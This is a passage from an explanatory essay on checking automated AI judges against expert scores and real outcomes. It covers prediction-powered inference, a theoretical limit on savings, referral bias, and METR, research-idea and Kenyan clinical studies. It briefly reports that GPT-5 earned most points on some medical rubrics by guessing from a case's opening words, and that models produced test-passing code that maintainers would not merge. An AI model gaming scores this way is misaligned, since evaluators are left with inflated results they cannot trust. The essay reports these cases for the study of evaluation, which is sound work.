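Fiedler advises reporting J for each system and the difference between them, but measuring the difference requires expert scores for both systems, which removes much of the saving in expert scoring. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate expert scores for each system stayed reliable as the gap in J grew, while shared correction became worse than no correction. A hospital comparing two systems should therefore have experts score a random sample of reports from each, preferably on the same images.

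Other methods avoid expert scores. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) infers error rates from several imperfect measurements of the same items. This works if the measurements' errors are independent after accounting for features such as an item's difficulty. Judges often make the same mistakes, as Afrasyab's four apparently did, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence that they were right.

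### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many expert labels an automated judge can save. For yes-or-no verdicts, they show that no unbiased estimator using the same random samples is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Even an unlimited number of automated verdicts therefore multiplies the effective number of expert verdicts by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). This factor is at most two if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers are, because ρ² then can't exceed 0.5.

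For example, take a system that gets 90 of 100 reports right and a judge that also gives the right verdict on 90. The judge's ten mistakes can fall in different places:

| The judge's ten mistakes | Reports it accepts | Correlation with experts | Most that 100 expert verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten good reports | 80 | 0.67 | 180 |
| Rejects five good ones, accepts five bad ones | 90 | 0.44 | 125 |
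| Accepts all ten bad reports | 100 | Undefined | 100 |

Agreement is 90% in every row, but the saving ranges from almost half to nothing. In the last row, the judge accepts everything, so it provides no information. Good systems make few mistakes, so a judge with even a modest error rate produces about as many false verdicts as there are real failures.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. With 90% agreement, the judge's acceptance rate for a system can be up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. Uncorrected verdicts are therefore certain to rank two systems correctly only if the systems differ by more than 20 points.

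The limit assumes that each verdict is yes or no, that the expert's verdict counts as the truth, and that the experts score a random sample. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds. This last assumption is the most likely to fail, because checking work can be easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. A similar limit applies to a judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts, at least with prediction-powered inference.

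Exceeding the limit is hard even for a judge that is better than the system. If a system succeeds 60% of the time and the judge is right 85% of the time, wrongly passing as many outputs as it wrongly fails, adding the judge's verdicts makes each expert verdict worth only 1.9 expert verdicts alone. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge and system that meet its conditions.

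The limit doesn't directly cover averages on longer scales, where the correlation determines how many expert reviews are saved. In the study of German law exams, the judge's scores correlated at 0.64 with the reviewers' average on solutions written by AI alone. At that correlation, 100 solutions with expert reviews and 1,900 without would estimate the average score about as precisely as 164 with reviews. This saving is useful, but the hospital or law school still needs experts for every new system.

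### Mapping judge scores onto expert scores

The methods so far correct an average. To predict what an expert would give a particular report, an evaluator needs a model that links the two sets of scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present one called Bridge. It extends the ordered logit model by assuming that people and the judge respond to the same hidden quality, but that other features also affect the judge:

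judge's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ × features

The features can include length, formatting or tone, and γ measures how much each one shifts the judge relative to people. People and the judge have separate thresholds between levels. To fit the model, the evaluator obtains the judge's probability of giving each level, either from the language model's output probabilities or by running the judge many times. The evaluator then converts these probabilities into a hidden score for each artefact and fits an ordered logit regression that predicts the human scores from the hidden scores and the features.

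Suppose β is 1, the human thresholds are −1, 0.5 and 2, and every 100 words above the average length add 0.5 to the judge's hidden score. A report of average length with a hidden score of 2 has a 50% chance of getting a 4 from a radiologist. For a report with the same hidden score that is 200 words longer than average, the model subtracts 1 from the score, and the chance falls to 27%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on two benchmarks and found that the adjusted scores agreed better with human ratings, even without features. But γ describes only how the judge differs from people, so it doesn't show which of them is right. If the radiologists also favour long reports, a γ of zero for length means only that the judge favours them as much as the radiologists do. The mapping also depends on the model being roughly correct and on features relating to scores in the same way for new systems.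 Evaluators can protect an average against both problems by using Bridge's predictions as the automated score in prediction-powered inference, with fresh expert scores for the correction. A wrong model then only makes the estimated average less precise.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a metric from human ratings. A language model writes 17 candidate metrics for a task, mostly single criteria and rubrics, and the method adds suitable ones from a bank of 48 existing metrics. A regression on fewer than 100 human ratings then picks the most useful candidates and weights them. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the resulting metric ranked outputs more like people did than a plain judge on all five tasks, but the gain varied widely. Kendall's tau rose from 0.27 to 0.38 for product descriptions and only from 0.33 to 0.34 for chatbot answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, tau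 for travel plans fell from 0.20 to −0.03. Most of the human ratings measured users' reactions, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggested edit, so the results don't show how well the method would reproduce specialist scores.

*Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, by Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri at Amazon, turned written feedback from learning designers into rubrics for an automated judge. In the first check, on 13 pieces of training material with 60 expert ratings, the judge's scores were slightly lenient and had a Pearson correlation of 0.31 with the experts'. At that correlation, combining 100 expert scores with 1,900 automated ones would give an estimate about as precise as 110 expert scores alone. The rubrics may well help experts state what they want, but so far they save little expert time.

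### Sending doubtful artefacts to experts

A hospital can also let the judge handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist, for example those that the judge scores differently on repeated runs. This makes sense for deciding which reports go out, because experts spend their time where the judge is most likely to be wrong. But the experts' scores are then no longer a random sample, so using them to estimate an average causes bias.

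Suppose the judge is confident about 1,600 of the 2,000 reports and unsure about 400:

| | Reports | Judge accepts | Radiologist would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | 1,600 | 90% | 85% |
| **Unsure** | 400 | 50% | 30% |
| **All** | 2,000 | 82% | 74% |

If the radiologist reads all 400 doubtful reports and the hospital uses the judge's verdicts for the rest, its estimate is 78%. That is 4 points too high, because nobody checks the judge's confident mistakes. If the hospital corrects all the reports by the 20-point error found on the doubtful ones, its estimate is 62%, which is 12 points too low.

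To avoid the bias, the hospital must give every report some known chance of going to the radiologist and weight each score by the inverse of that chance. It could send her 50 reports from each group. Each confident report she scores then represents 32 confident reports, and each doubtful one represents 8 doubtful reports. If the sample reflects the table, the weighted correction is (1,600 × 5 + 400 × 20) / 2,000 = 8 points, which gives the correct 74%. Without the weights, the correction would be 12.5 points and the estimate 69.5%.

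Referral can also distort comparisons between systems. If radiologists are stricter than the judge, a system whose reports more often get low-confidence scores from the judge will have more of them referred to radiologists, and will score lower even if its reports are just as good. Dorner and colleagues raise this concern about judges that abstain when their confidence is low. Weighting the scores separately within each system corrects the distortion.

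### What a weighted sum hides

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of score is a weighted sum, for instance with half the weight on the expert and half on the judge. The weight multiplies the judge's score itself, so if the judge scores 0.25 too high, an equal-weight sum is 0.125 too high, however many reports the hospital scores. The formula with λ avoids this bias because λ multiplies a difference that is zero on average, so a poor choice of λ only reduces precision.

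The choice of weights can decide which system wins. Suppose experts give system X an average of 3.0 and system Y 2.8, while an automated judge gives X 2.8 and Y 3.2. With equal weights, Y wins by 3.0 to 2.9. With 80% of the weight on the experts, X wins by 2.96 to 2.88. X wins whenever the experts' weight is above two thirds, and nothing in the scores indicates which weight is right. The score with the larger spread also has more influence on the ranking than its weight suggests.

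Combining the scores for a single report hides disagreement. A report scored 1 by the radiologist and 4 by the judge averages 2.5, the same as one scored 2 and 3, but only the first may be unusable. A hospital could prevent this by requiring a minimum expert score, however high the automated score is.

A weighted sum of expert and automated scores is defensible when they measure different things that the organisation values. For example, software tests can measure whether code works, while an expert scores whether colleagues can maintain it. The weights are then a policy choice, and the evaluator should publish both scores so that readers can apply their own weights. When both scores are meant to measure the same quality, using the expert scores to correct the automated ones is more useful than averaging them.

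## Checking both kinds of score against what happened to the work

Every correction in the previous section relies on the expert's score being correct. Suppose the radiologist and the automated judge accept the same 90 of 100 X-ray reports and reject the same ten, so kappa is 1. A month later, follow-up scans show that eight of the accepted reports missed a fracture. No agreement coefficient could have detected these errors, because both scorers made them.

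Outcomes are a stronger check because they don't depend on a reader's impression of the work. Evaluators can find out whether a report led to the right treatment, whether a software project accepted a code change, or whether a research idea worked when someone tried it. If high-scoring work does no better than low-scoring work, the score isn't valid for that purpose, however reliable it is.

### Code changes that passed their tests

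*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes an AI agent's attempts at 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed all of those programmers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its code changes by hand and found none that the project could merge, or adopt, without substantial further work.

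| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

For 14 of the 15 changes, the tests and the reviewers agreed on whether the core function worked, so the tests measured what they were written to measure. But the other problems were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed, so a pass gave no information about them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

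This study is too small to show how often passing code is mergeable. Zero out of four is compatible with a true rate of up to 60%. The reviewers also didn't run these projects themselves, and they didn't review any human-written changes for comparison.

METR addressed these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real programming problems and the tests from the original fixes. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them who or what had written any of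 the changes.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but the maintainers would have merged a change for only about 21%. Among AI changes that had passed the tests, the maintainers accepted a little under 40%. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which were already part of the project, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68. This raises the 21% to about 31%, and METR puts the remaining gap at 24 percentage points.

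Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad change. The 68% is based on 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. Even 17 points is a large gap. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

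Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection: poor code quality (such as long-winded code that ignored the project's standards), damage to other parts of the project, or failure to fix the issue. The mix of reasons differed by model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, 61 and 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

The gap also differed by project: it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference may come from how strict one reviewer was rather than from the project. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different changes, so their reviews can't show how often two maintainers would agree.

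Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change, not every valid solution. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes on 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. METR did not choose these changes at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would roughly halve the adjusted gap.

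METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of mergeable work. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after feedback. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since come out, so the 24 points describe past models rather than current ones.

One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the metric. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks and grading criteria come from maintainers of 36 projects, with over 40 hours of work on each task. The criteria separate "blockers", which would stop a merge, from lesser faults such as poor style. METR's maintainers often rejected changes for code quality, so people evidently disagree about which faults should stop a merge. Such a metric still only predicts the maintainers' decision, so somebody has to check its predictions against real decisions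 from time to time.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

A code change already exists when a reviewer scores it. A research proposal requires the reviewer to guess what would happen if somebody carried it out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 79 experts in language processing score such proposals from 1 to 10, in 298 reviews. Researchers had written 49 of the ideas. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others, with one set of 49 ranked by the agent and another 49 picked by a researcher from its output. (The two AI sets shared 17 ideas.)

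The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas. The AI ideas picked by the agent scored 5.6 for novelty and those picked by the researcher scored 5.8, compared with 4.9 for the human ideas. On overall quality, the agent's picks scored 4.8, only slightly above the human ideas at 4.7, while the researcher's picks scored 5.3. Reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their excitement scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores.

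The reviewers hardly agreed on which ideas were good. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers at two machine-learning conferences agreed more often, at 66% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for a set of papers at ICLR 2024. Automated judges matched the experts' sorting between 43% and 53% of the time.

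Then other researchers carried out some of the ideas. For Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each took a randomly assigned idea, 19 human and 24 AI, and spent an average of 103 hours implementing it and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. A panel of 58 experts, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results:

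| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four dimensions. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every dimension, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per idea. The experiment therefore shows that the first panel overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it does not show that the human ideas were better.

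The written reviews suggest why. Before execution, several reviewers scored an idea assuming its experiments would succeed. After execution, reviewers could see that one method did little better than a simple prompt, and they noticed missing comparisons, poorly chosen metrics and high computing costs. AI ideas also tended to be too ambitious for a three-month project. Six of them proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automated scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the findings.

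Part of the drop may be due to chance. AI ideas led human ideas on expected effectiveness by 0.4 to 0.5 points across the full sets in the first study, but by 1.17 points among the ideas that researchers carried out. If the larger lead came from unusually generous reviews of those AI ideas, a new panel would have scored the two groups closer together even without any experiments. That could explain 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' drops in effectiveness. Si and colleagues could have tested this by having the second panel also score the original proposals.

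The first scores were of little use for choosing a single idea. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The samples are small, with 95% intervals of about −0.48 to 0.32 and −0.32 to 0.57, so a moderate positive relation remains possible. Reviewers also barely agreed with each other, which weakens any correlation their scores can show. More reviewers per proposal would reduce that noise, but not a shared tendency to be impressed by ambitious plans.

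### A clinical tool and its patients

In medicine, researchers have collected expert scores, automated scores and patient outcomes for almost the same AI system. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice where it finds a problem.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 physicians scored the records of 5,666 visits from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Two physicians who scored the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22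 to 0.29.

Two automated judges found larger reductions in treatment errors, 22% according to GPT-4.1 and 19% according to o3. On errors in taking the patient's history, both judges also agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. This could mean that the judges were better at detecting a real effect, because noise in the physicians' scores makes the two groups look more alike than they are. But OpenAI made both the judges and the model behind the tool, so the judges may have scored notes higher simply because the notes followed advice the judges would also have given.

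The patients' own reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This 12% relative drop is close to the drop in treatment errors that the physicians found, but it was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

In a later randomised trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and analysed 9,347 patients. Expert physicians judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were each about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool.

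Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other.

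The trial doesn't show that the expert scores were wrong. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so better care could have reduced failures only slightly.

But better notes in the trial may not mean better care. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes could improve more than the treatment did. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant improvement in specific practices, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever and treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

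Both studies compare groups of patients. A direct test of the scores would check whether patients whose visits scored well recovered more often than those whose visits scored badly. At a failure rate of 2%, the 2,000 scored visits would include only about 40 failures, so this test would need many more visits.

### Failures that tests and experts miss

In METR's studies, reviewers found missing documentation, breaches of a project's standards and damage to unrelated code, none of which the tests had detected. They also found faults in the core function that the tests had missed, including in one of the four changes that passed the tests in 2025.

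These studies provide much less evidence about bugs that tests catch and reviewers miss. The maintainers mostly saw changes that had already passed the tests, and METR told them so. They also couldn't run the tests. A maintainer approved failing code on only one issue. METR treats the test result as wrong in that case, but the maintainer may have missed a real bug.

Si and colleagues provide clearer evidence in that direction, because carrying out an idea is a kind of test. Experts could not tell from reading a proposal that its method would barely beat a simple alternative. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, and the researcher who carried it out had to drop that part. Such problems can be hard to see in a well-written plan. Similarly, GPT-5 earned most of the points on some medical rubrics by guessing from a case's opening words.

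Evaluators who can test the work should therefore test it before paying for expert review, and ask the experts about what the tests don't cover. To learn how many bugs the experts miss, they also need to include some work that failed the tests and hide the test results from the reviewers.

### Problems with outcomes

Outcomes arrive late. The trial in Kenya enrolled its last patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, by which time newer models had replaced GPT-4o. Shorter follow-up gives results sooner but misses slow effects. The benefits of better continuity of care may take more than two weeks to appear, and a merge decision can't show whether the code will be easy to maintain in three years.

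People also tend to see outcomes only for work that somebody chose to use. If the hospital sends out only the reports that a radiologist scores 4, it won't learn how many of the others would have been fine. Selection also makes a score look less predictive than it is. If a score and later success are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.50 across all reports, they correlate at only about 0.28 among the 30% of reports with the highest scores. The hospital can't send patients bad reports to test the scores, but it can compare a random sample of all reports, including rejected ones, with later scans of the same patients.

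Si and colleagues limited this problem by assigning ideas at random, though only 43 of the 66 researchers who signed up finished. Of the other 23, one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons.

Many outcomes are also expert judgments. A maintainer decides whether to merge a change, and reviewers scored the executed research ideas. In the Kenyan trial, the same panel of six physicians judged the notes and decided which events counted as treatment failures. These judgments are better informed than a first reading because they draw on experimental results or on what happened to a patient, but they carry some of the same noise. Maintainers rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had merged, which gives an idea of the amount of noise.

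Outcomes that require less judgement are often too rare to be useful. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalised. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Evaluators who have only a few outcomes can use the λ formula from the previous section to get a more precise estimate by adding expert scores. The outcome replaces the expert's score in the formula, and the expert's score replaces the judge's. This helps only if the expert's score predicts the outcome. At the correlation of 0.16 for human research ideas, even unlimited expert scores would make an estimate from 100 executed ideas only about as precise as one from 103 executed ideas without those scores.
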